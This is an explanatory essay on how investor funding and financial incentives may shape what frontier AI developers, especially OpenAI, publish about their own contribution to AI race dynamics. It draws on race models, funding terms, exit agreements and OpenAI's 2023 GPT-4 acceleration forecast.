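# How funding and investor expectations affect what AI developers publish about their own part in the AI race

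## What it means for an AI developer to study its own part in the race

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few of these companies compete closely, and when one advances, the others feel pressure to go faster or spend less on safety, a pattern known as race dynamics. They also need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and the investors who supply the money are mostly paying for rapid progress. So a developer that studied its own pace and found that it made AI more dangerous could lose money by publishing the result.

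Self-critical race analysis is a developer's own research on whether its pace, releases or spending speed up the field and raise risk. Developers already publish a good deal of safety research, but most of it concerns models: what a model can do, or whether it misbehaves. Self-critical race analysis concerns the company. It would ask questions like these:

- Did our release bring forward a rival's? To answer, a developer would need some idea of when the rival had meant to launch.
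- Did our spending shorten timelines, meaning the time left until AI reaches some dangerous level of ability? This calls for an estimate of how the field would have moved without the company.
- Did our deadlines cut testing? This is the easiest of the three, because the company's own files hold both the tests it planned and the tests it ran.

AI developers have at least an initial reason to study their own part in the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes developers responding to a rival's breakthrough with quick releases, often compromising planned safety evaluations.

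### Why racing might raise risk

The best-known formal argument comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

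A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The ceiling µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team trims its precautions by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing an equally careful rival win. The cut also makes the team's own AI riskier by ε, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain and the loss balance, at s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, they stay at full safety. With more rivals, each team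 is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

Knowledge of rivals does its damage differently. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. It sets its precautions at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. With a large lead it can afford complete safety, and with a narrow one hardly any. At µ = 2 the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

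| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams gamble and they seldom win against many competitors.

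The result about information is the shakier of the two. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reworks the model and finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly settles the race. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can each stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they develop the technology only up to a definite limit. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The paper opens with the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added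 that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Another dispute is whether racing benefits the racer at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racers give up some safety for advantage, but argues that racing is not in their own interest because it also makes opponents more likely to race.

Experimental evidence is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The results did not support either preregistered hypothesis. Raising the maximum private risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did people's general taste for risk. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more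 when they were behind. This pattern fits the theory, but it was found after the fact in volunteers playing a game.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model investors. The natural place to add them would be e, because a company whose financing pays off mainly if it comes first has more to lose from a rival's success.

### The main developers and their money

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Google and Meta have had public shareholders for years and pay for AI largely from advertising revenue. OpenAI is private and relies on funding rounds, sales of new shares to selected investors, which have raised tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic did the same until November 2026, when it held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public.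 The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that Anthropic is the first exclusively AI company to go public, whereas SpaceX already had a successful rocket business. Bad news about the AI race would therefore affect nearly all of the business that investors in Anthropic or OpenAI own shares in, but only part of the business for shareholders in Google, Meta or SpaceX.

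### Four ways a finding can be missing

Companies in other industries have long kept inconvenient research from the public. In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) drew on 68 publications to catalogue how companies in eight sectors, including tobacco and gambling but not software, influenced science. Because they searched only for work on corporate influence, their review shows what companies have done but gives little indication of how often they do it.

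The simplest reason a developer might publish nothing about its part in the race is that nobody asked the question. Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that outsiders think is worth doing but that nobody funds, finishes or notices. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) draws in part on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities. The researchers described unwritten rules more often than formal bans. They had learned these rules by watching a colleague get into trouble, and several had censored themselves as a result. The pressure often came from activists, such as animal rights groups, rather than from funders. So even when researchers censor themselves, investors may not be the cause.

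A study may also be missing because someone proposed it and the company refused. Recently unredacted court documents describe Meta rejecting internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Unlike a question nobody raised, such a refusal leaves at least a proposal and a reply in someone's files.

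A company may also do the research and withhold the results, as Meta is accused of doing. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which tested the effects of not using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a filing in which lawyers for American school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and published nothing. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed.

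Finally, a company can publish a finding in softened form. This is harder to spot because a paper does appear, and it may be sound. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* summarises evidence that industry-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor's product even after accounting for differences in method. The likely causes are the framing of the question, how researchers conduct the study, and incomplete reporting. An AI developer might soften a finding by describing a race among "actors" in general and leaving out its own launches.

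When an AI developer has published no paper on its own part in the race, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether nobody asked the question, the company refused the project, or it withheld the study. They would need some information from inside the company.

### Explanations that compete with investor pressure

Even proof that an AI developer withheld information doesn't establish why. At least five explanations other than funding and investor expectations are plausible, and they leave somewhat different evidence.

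Trade secrecy is the most obvious reason for a developer to withhold a study of its own part in the race. A serious study of whether one launch hastened another would contain release plans, computing budgets and whatever the company knows about its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats secrecy as a likely product of racing itself, so it would affect even a developer with no outside investors. If secrecy were the only reason, the company should also withhold flattering findings of the same kind. Secrecy can be a pretext, and Legg and colleagues list "proprietary information" claims among the ways companies kept evidence from courts.

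Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, so lawyers have reason to worry about any document on how rivals would respond if the company slowed down. They have much less reason to worry about a purely internal question, such as whether a deadline reduced the amount of testing. Antitrust risk would not justify a developer's silence on that question.

Fear of political retaliation could similarly keep developers silent. Governments buy AI services, grant permits for data centres and control exports of chips. A government that treats speed as a national goal might resent a company saying publicly that speed is the problem. This silence would probably come and go with changes of government.

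The effect may also be very hard to measure. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three competing laboratories. They get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months if they race and in 69 under a common limit on research. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research, from 50% to 25%, delays arrival only to 22.1 months, because the stock of chips keeps growing. If a single laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. How much of the danger is due to competition for the prize depends on the order in which the causes are removed and on the assumed risk of catastrophe. Removing that competition first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, but the average over the two possible orders is 65%, or 44% with a lower assumed risk of catastrophe. Gan offers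 these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. A real developer would know far less about its own race than Gan knows about the modeled one, and might reasonably decide that it had nothing solid to publish. This excuse, too, is weakest for the question about testing.

The last explanation is sincere belief. Some developers think a careful company at the front raises its rivals' standards (the "race to the top" argument), and so may see little point in studying whether their presence does harm. This belief is hard to separate from investor pressure because both lead to the same choices. Asking staff would not settle which one is at work. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies disagree on whether industry ties skew academic research, and that many rely on interviews with researchers who may overlook outside influences on their own choices.

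### What would count as evidence

Internal documents are the strongest evidence, and most of what anyone knows about older industries comes from them. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, the release of millions of pages of company files let researchers see how tobacco firms shaped results. Named witnesses are the next strongest, because others can check what they were in a position to know and the company can respond. Either kind of evidence is much stronger if it includes a stated financial reason, such as an executive writing that a paper would upset a funding round.

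The Project Mercury filing is good evidence that Meta had a finding and did not publish it, but it does not show that investors were the reason. It quotes company documents, including an unnamed researcher who insisted that the results were valid. However, the lawyers chose the quotations, and the underlying documents were not public when they filed. The internal objection they report was that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results, not that investors might react badly. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to end a separate trial brought by states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), but companies settle for many reasons, so the settlement does not establish a motive either.

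When no document explains why a developer held back work, a comparison can help. One might compare a company before and after it came to depend on outside money, or two companies with similar secrets and legal exposure but different financing. If Google, with its advertising revenue, holds back the same kind of work as OpenAI, OpenAI's funding rounds explain less than they seemed to. The comparison is imperfect because Google also has shareholders.

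Timing alone is weak evidence that a funding deal led a developer to cancel a project, because large developers raise money, or prepare to, so often that almost any cancellation will fall close to some deal. Anonymous accounts are also weak evidence, though sometimes no other evidence is available. They may be accurate, and several independent accounts are better than one, but a reader can't tell what the source saw or whether the source had a quarrel with the company.

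## OpenAI's funding rounds and Stargate

OpenAI raised money from investors three times between October 2024 and March 2026, and its valuation rose more than fivefold over that period. A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by what investors pay for a part of it. In the March 2026 round, investors committed $122 billion for about 14% of OpenAI, which valued the company at $852 billion including the new money (the "post-money" valuation) and $730 billion without it (the "pre-money" valuation).

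| Round | New money | Post-money valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank and co-investors |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |

Most of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is based on revenue that it doesn't have yet. In March 2026 the company was taking in about $2 billion a month, so investors were paying roughly 35 times its annual revenue. It was also still burning cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, against about $36 billion in 2026. Investors who bought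 at $852 billion have a strong interest in that growth arriving on time.

In the same presentation, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. The March round would cover less than half of that, so the company has to keep raising money from investors or lenders. By October 2026 it was seeking about $30 billion more at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars* (Kitson, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI wanted commitments before Anthropic's IPO in mid-November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted to wait before taking OpenAI public, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026).

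### What OpenAI told investors

OpenAI's announcements of these rounds are mostly about going faster and buying more computing power. In *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024), OpenAI promised to "accelerate progress on our mission" and increase its computing capacity. In *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), it said the money would let it "push the frontiers of AI research even further". By February 2026, when it announced the first $110 billion of the latest round in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI was describing a contest: "Leadership will be defined by who can scale infrastructure fast enough to meet demand."

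When the round closed a month later, OpenAI (2026) described its business as a "flywheel" in which more computing power produces better models, better models make better products, and the products bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. The company also said its revenue was growing four times faster than Alphabet's or Meta's had at the same stage. The announcement is long and does not mention safety. Investors had just put $122 billion into this business, and research concluding that OpenAI should release its models more slowly would be an argument against the flywheel.

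Funding announcements are a kind of advertising, and few companies use them to discuss risk. OpenAI's show what it thought investors wanted to hear, which is a little different from what they demanded. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, gave its own reasons in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It called OpenAI the partner closest to achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities, and described massive computing power as essential to getting there. So at least one large investor was, by its own account, paying for progress towards AGI.

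### Money that depends on an event

OpenAI's last two funding rounds both included conditional funding, which is money an investor has promised but pays only if a stated event occurs. The conditions on these payments are the natural place to look for any contract term that would give OpenAI a direct financial reason to withhold a finding about its own pace.

SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and planned for co-investors to provide up to $10 billion of it. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary completed a "recapitalization" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion, so missing the deadline would have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. The recapitalization meant changing who receives the subsidiary's profits so that investors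 could hold more conventional shares. In October 2025 the company reorganised as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December, and its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) gives a final total of $41 billion including co-investors.

This condition concerned OpenAI's legal structure and did not depend on how fast its models improved. It may have indirectly affected what OpenAI published. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the reorganisation, so OpenAI had a reason to avoid alarming public officials during 2025. But that reason would apply to any embarrassing news, and the officials might have welcomed a candid study of safety.

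Amazon's terms come closer to rewarding speed. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at the end of March and another $35 billion later. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, gives the main terms. Amazon could buy the later shares at any time, but it had to buy all that remained once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Any remaining obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

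The milestone was probably AGI. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported this in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, citing three people involved, but the companies were still negotiating at the time. After the round closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, identifies that milestone as AGI.

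GeekWire found that the definition is blacked out in the public copy of the contract, so outsiders can't confirm the reports. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not the trigger. But the remark doesn't contradict the reports, because they describe a payment that falls due at AGI, not a deal that stops then.

A clause like this would give OpenAI a $35 billion incentive to reach AGI early, or at least to declare that it had. The incentive was weakened by the fact that an IPO would have released the same money, and it ended once Amazon had paid in full. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon had done so by the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had not gone public and Amazon gave no reason for paying. Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion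 after 30 June. A mandatory purchase would have covered all the remaining shares within five business days, so Amazon chose to make at least the first payment, unless the two fell within days of each other around the end of June. It did so even though ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had projected.

SoftBank's $30 billion investment in OpenAI's 2026 round had only customary closing conditions. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three payments of $10 billion, in April, July and October, which an OpenAI listing could bring forward. SoftBank borrowed all of the July payment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), so its lenders now also have some interest in OpenAI's valuation.

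None of the terms these companies have made public mentions research or publication. The public copy of the Amazon contract omits the events that could end Amazon's obligation, so the full contract could include a clause about damaging disclosures, but there is no evidence that it does.

Informal pressure from investors may matter more than any contract clause. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that OpenAI uses, signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion but ended up buying a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). An investor who hasn't signed a binding contract can pull back for any reason, including a worrying paper, without explaining why. Nothing connects Nvidia's smaller stake to safety research, but the reduction shows how much money can depend on an investor's goodwill.

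### Stargate and the computing bill

OpenAI spends much of the money it raises on computing power. Its best-known data-centre project is Stargate, which it announced in January 2025 with the cloud company Oracle, the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX and SoftBank. The partners said they planned to invest $500 billion over four years.

They have built only part of it. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was up and running. Several larger sites are still going up:

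- **Stargate Frontier**, in Shackelford County, Texas. Construction was well under way in October 2026, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. A gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. The state approved the gas plant only in November, and an earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs.
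- **Stargate New Mexico**, which was under construction in September 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 it will have as much computing power as 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Eighteen months after Stargate's launch, the Russian technology site ServerNews described the project as facing serious risks (*Stargate*, 2026). OpenAI has nevertheless kept adding sites. In July 2026 it was planning a $30 billion, 3.2 GW data centre in Georgia (Collins, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, 2026). In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026).

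Stargate is only part of the total. In September 2026, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, by the Chinese financial journalists 鲍 and 张, listed the largest contracts OpenAI had signed, as distinct from what it expects to spend. OpenAI had agreed to spend $138 billion over eight years with Amazon's cloud business and $250 billion with Microsoft's, with no published timetable for the Microsoft spending. Its contracts with Oracle came to 6 GW, most of it still in development.

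The forecasts are larger and have been rising. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). The July presentation gave $856 billion, but Stan warns that this number covers "infrastructure" as well as computing, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition. OpenAI appears to plan to spend between $750 billion and $856 billion by 2030. How much of this it could cancel depends on contracts that are mostly private.

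Through these contracts, some of OpenAI's investors are also its suppliers. Amazon invested $50 billion, and on the day it signed, OpenAI agreed to spend an extra $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, and SoftBank is now OpenAI's landlord as well as its shareholder. If OpenAI slowed down, all three would lose money on both their shares and their business with OpenAI, so they would have more reason to object than a pension fund that only owned shares.

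### What a delay would cost

*The numbers below are an illustration. They are not estimates of OpenAI's real finances.*

Suppose investors value OpenAI at $852 billion and use a discount rate of 12%, which means they regard $1.12 next year as worth $1 today. If everything they expect to receive arrives one year late, the company is worth 852 ÷ 1.12, or about $761 billion, which is $91 billion (10.7%) less.

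If OpenAI's researchers wrote a paper finding that the company's release schedule was making AI more dangerous, regulators, customers or OpenAI's own board might act on it. If the paper raised the chance of a one-year delay by five percentage points, its expected cost would be 5% of $91 billion, or about $4.6 billion. An executive who thought in these terms might well prefer not to publish it.

But the same paper could also appeal to investors. A finding that OpenAI's launches speed up the whole field implies that OpenAI is very influential, and a warning that a technology is dangerous implies that it is powerful. If investors come to see the technology as 1% more valuable because of the paper, the company gains $8.5 billion, about $4 billion more than the added risk of delay costs it. It would break even if the technology's perceived value rose by a little over half a percent.

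Whether self-critical research hurts a developer's valuation is therefore an empirical question, and investors' preference for speed doesn't settle it. The answer also depends on two factors that the simple sum leaves out.

One of them is fixed costs. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's spending would be delayed along with its income, but landlords and cloud companies may still want to be paid on the original dates. Suppose the $852 billion is what remains after subtracting $600 billion of unavoidable bills from $1,452 billion of expected income, all in today's money. If the income arrived a year late but the bills were still due on time, the delay would cost 10.7% of the $1,452 billion, or $156 billion. Every computing contract that OpenAI can't cancel makes it more sensitive to delay, so the pressure on it should have grown as it signed more of them.

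The other is whether competitors slow down too. If every developer loses a year, each still has the same rivals and roughly the same share of the market when the returns finally come. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to the others, and some won't come back. Suppose it expected 30% of the market and gets 25%:

| Scenario | Value of the company | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $852 billion | none |
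| Every developer loses a year | $761 billion | $91 billion |
| Only this company loses a year, and its market share falls from 30% to 25% | $634 billion | $218 billion |

The drop in market share is an invented figure. It affects the size of the gap but not its direction, as long as a company that delays alone loses any customers at all. If investors' money shapes what developers say, we would expect developers to be more willing to call for everyone to slow down than to slow down alone. The conditional pause that Hassabis and Amodei favoured would cost shareholders less than a lone delay.

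A developer that cared only about safety might also call for joint slowing. Slowing down alone adds only limited safety in Gan's model, and it might also let a less careful developer take the lead. A call for joint slowing is therefore weak evidence of investor influence.

Research offers a somewhat better test, because a company can study its own releases without waiting for its rivals. A paper on the race in general mostly raises the chance that everyone slows down, and a rise of five percentage points costs the company $4.6 billion. A paper on the company's own launches mostly raises the chance that it alone has to slow down, and the same rise costs it $10.9 billion. If either paper also adds 1% to the perceived value of the technology, the company gains overall from the general paper but loses about $2.4 billion from the specific one. So a company under investor pressure should be willing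 to publish on "race dynamics" but much more reluctant to publish on itself. Trade secrecy would produce some of the same reluctance.

Financing should also affect what companies say about a pause. Google can cover its costs during a joint pause with advertising revenue, while OpenAI would still have bills to pay and little income from outside AI. If fixed costs drive what companies say, OpenAI should be less supportive than Google of even a pause that binds everyone.

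### Staff shares and the exit agreements

The researchers who would write such a paper have a personal stake in OpenAI's valuation. They receive part of their pay as equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. Because OpenAI is private, they can't sell their equity on a stock exchange and must wait for the company to arrange a sale. It allowed one in February 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion, according to Gizmodo.

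Part of the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $852 billion is new cash from investors. Comparing each round's pre-money valuation with the previous round's post-money valuation removes that cash and leaves a gain of about sevenfold. This rough calculation ignores the 2025 reorganisation and any other new shares, so the true figure may well be lower. At a sevenfold gain, someone who held $1 million of equity in February 2024 and sold none of it had about $7 million on paper two years later. In the illustration above, a one-year delay for the whole field would cost this person $750,000, so a paper that made the delay five percentage points more likely would have an expected cost to them of $37,500.

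An expected loss of $37,500 probably wouldn't deter an author who thinks the company may be contributing to a catastrophe. But the author's colleagues, who didn't choose to write the paper, lose money too. If 1,000 of them have similar holdings, their combined expected loss is $37.5 million. An unwritten rule of the kind Frickel and colleagues describe could plausibly form this way without any investor intervening. Equity can also have the opposite effect, since an employee who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign and speak out.

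In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the promise existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left that spring without signing. He estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

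Altman replied within a day or so that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity, some of them signed by Altman. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. It also said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers.

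Many companies offer severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise them. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they put at risk pay that people had already earned. The documents are also unusually good evidence, since they attach a financial penalty to criticism and OpenAI admitted that they were real. The penalty was highest for long-serving staff, who tended to have the most equity and to know the most about how OpenAI made its decisions.

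The agreements are less informative about motive. They covered all criticism, from safety to office politics, and applied to departing employees rather than to papers by current staff. The published terms don't mention investors or funding rounds, and a company with no outside investors might also want former employees to keep quiet.

Dropping the clause removed a penalty for giving an opinion, though former employees still have the ordinary duty to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. They can now say that OpenAI is moving too fast, but if the company has an internal study of its own effect on the race, they can't publish it.

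## Two analyses of OpenAI's effect on the race in 2023

In 2023, OpenAI and one of its board members each published an analysis of whether the company's launches were making the AI race worse. In March, OpenAI published a forecast of how launching GPT-4, then its most capable model, would affect the race. In October, board member Helen Toner co-wrote a university paper that criticised the launch of ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, reprimanded her for it. Investors valued OpenAI that autumn at about a tenth of its 2026 valuation, so it had less to lose than in the later cases. But its investors already had a good deal of power, and they helped get Altman reinstated after the board fired him in November.

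### The GPT-4 forecast

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI released with the model, includes a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and how it tested for them. In a short section headed "Acceleration", OpenAI wrote that it was worried about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms, and shorter AI timelines. It called these dangers "acceleration risk".

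To find out how much GPT-4 would add to that risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters based on their track records in forecasting competitions. They predicted how concrete indicators of acceleration would change if OpenAI changed when it launched GPT-4, how it publicized the launch or how it sold the product.

OpenAI did not publish the questions, but forecasts like this usually compare two answers. In an invented example, forecasters see a 60% chance that a rival launches a similar model within a year if OpenAI launches in March, and a 45% chance if OpenAI waits until September. The estimated effect of launching early is then 15 percentage points. Only one of the two launches can happen, so nobody can check the forecast for the other. Forecasters' track records come from questions whose answers become known, so those records are an imperfect guide to their skill at this task.

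The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. OpenAI named two of them, delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. It did not report the forecasters' views on how it sold the product, the part of the release most closely tied to revenue.

OpenAI had also learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has a limited effect when a product offers new abilities that people can easily try. It gave no example, but ChatGPT fits the description well. OpenAI released it quietly in November 2022 as a "research preview", and it still became a sensation.

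In the same section, OpenAI separately evaluated international stability and concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed background conditions that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, export control agreements and know-how shared between scientists.

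OpenAI launched GPT-4 on the day it published all this, without waiting the extra six months. It said that acceleration risk was one reason it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. It didn't explain why it had decided against waiting longer, or say whether it had toned down the publicity.

OpenAI gave no probabilities, number of forecasters or list of indicators for the forecast, so readers can't tell how much the forecasters thought a six-month delay would slow the field. OpenAI described its approach as "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

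Even so, this finding was about OpenAI's own launch, the kind we would expect investor pressure to discourage most. Microsoft had by then agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in cash and computing credits. Yet OpenAI published the forecast, and nothing public suggests that Microsoft objected.

However, OpenAI risked little by publishing the forecast. The card came out with the product, too late for the forecast to delay it, and critics could do little with a prediction that included no estimate of the effect's size. Publishing it some months earlier, when customers and regulators could still have asked OpenAI to wait, would have been a much harder test of its willingness to disclose such a forecast.

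It is unclear whether OpenAI repeated this kind of analysis for later models. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) that its safety evaluations had found no significant increase in risk compared with existing models. That finding is about the model itself, and it could be true even if the launch made every rival hurry. In 2026, AI developers published reports on the related question of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

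### *Decoding Intentions* and costly signals

Seven months after GPT-4's release, *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) discussed the same system card. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the paper, which is about how outsiders can judge what AI developers intend. Toner was both CSET's director of strategy and a member of OpenAI's board. The first two case studies concern governments, and only the third discusses companies.

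The central idea is the costly signal. Anyone can promise to be careful, so a promise alone tells a listener little. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, whether political, reputational or financial, if it fails to follow through. A sender that doesn't mean what it says should find such a signal too expensive. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four kinds of cost:

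- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before release.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a government or company builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future, for example when a developer commits itself to accounting for the chips in its data centres.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does. Investing in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

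Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared OpenAI with Anthropic in their case study on companies. They treated the GPT-4 system card as OpenAI's signal that it was committed to safety. They wrote that researchers had liked the card but that it had done less to persuade a wider audience, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had published no comparable safety testing for ChatGPT, presumably because customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's success then alarmed the big technology companies. Competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for releasing products faster. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

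Anthropic's signal was to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude. It had built Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back "to avoid stoking the flames of AI hype", in the paper's words, quoted in *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board*. That reason no longer applied once OpenAI had released a similar product. Anthropic gave test users access and then launched Claude in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the revenue Anthropic had given up as an installment cost, and thought the sacrifice made its commitment to safety more credible. Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

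This contrast relies on examples and doesn't measure how much ChatGPT accelerated the race. Google did hurry after ChatGPT, but it might have hurried a few months later in response to another developer's chatbot. Anthropic's restraint lasted only until a competitor acted, so it can have slowed the field only a little. Anthropic also benefits from being seen as having made a large sacrifice, which is a reason for some caution about Amodei's account of how much it gave up.

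By the same standard, the acceleration forecast was a weak signal, because OpenAI made no promise in it about future launches that it could later back down from.

### Altman's objection

A few weeks before the board fired him, Altman met Toner to discuss the paper. That November, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times on an email in which Altman complained to colleagues that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He said that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection regulator, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. He also wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

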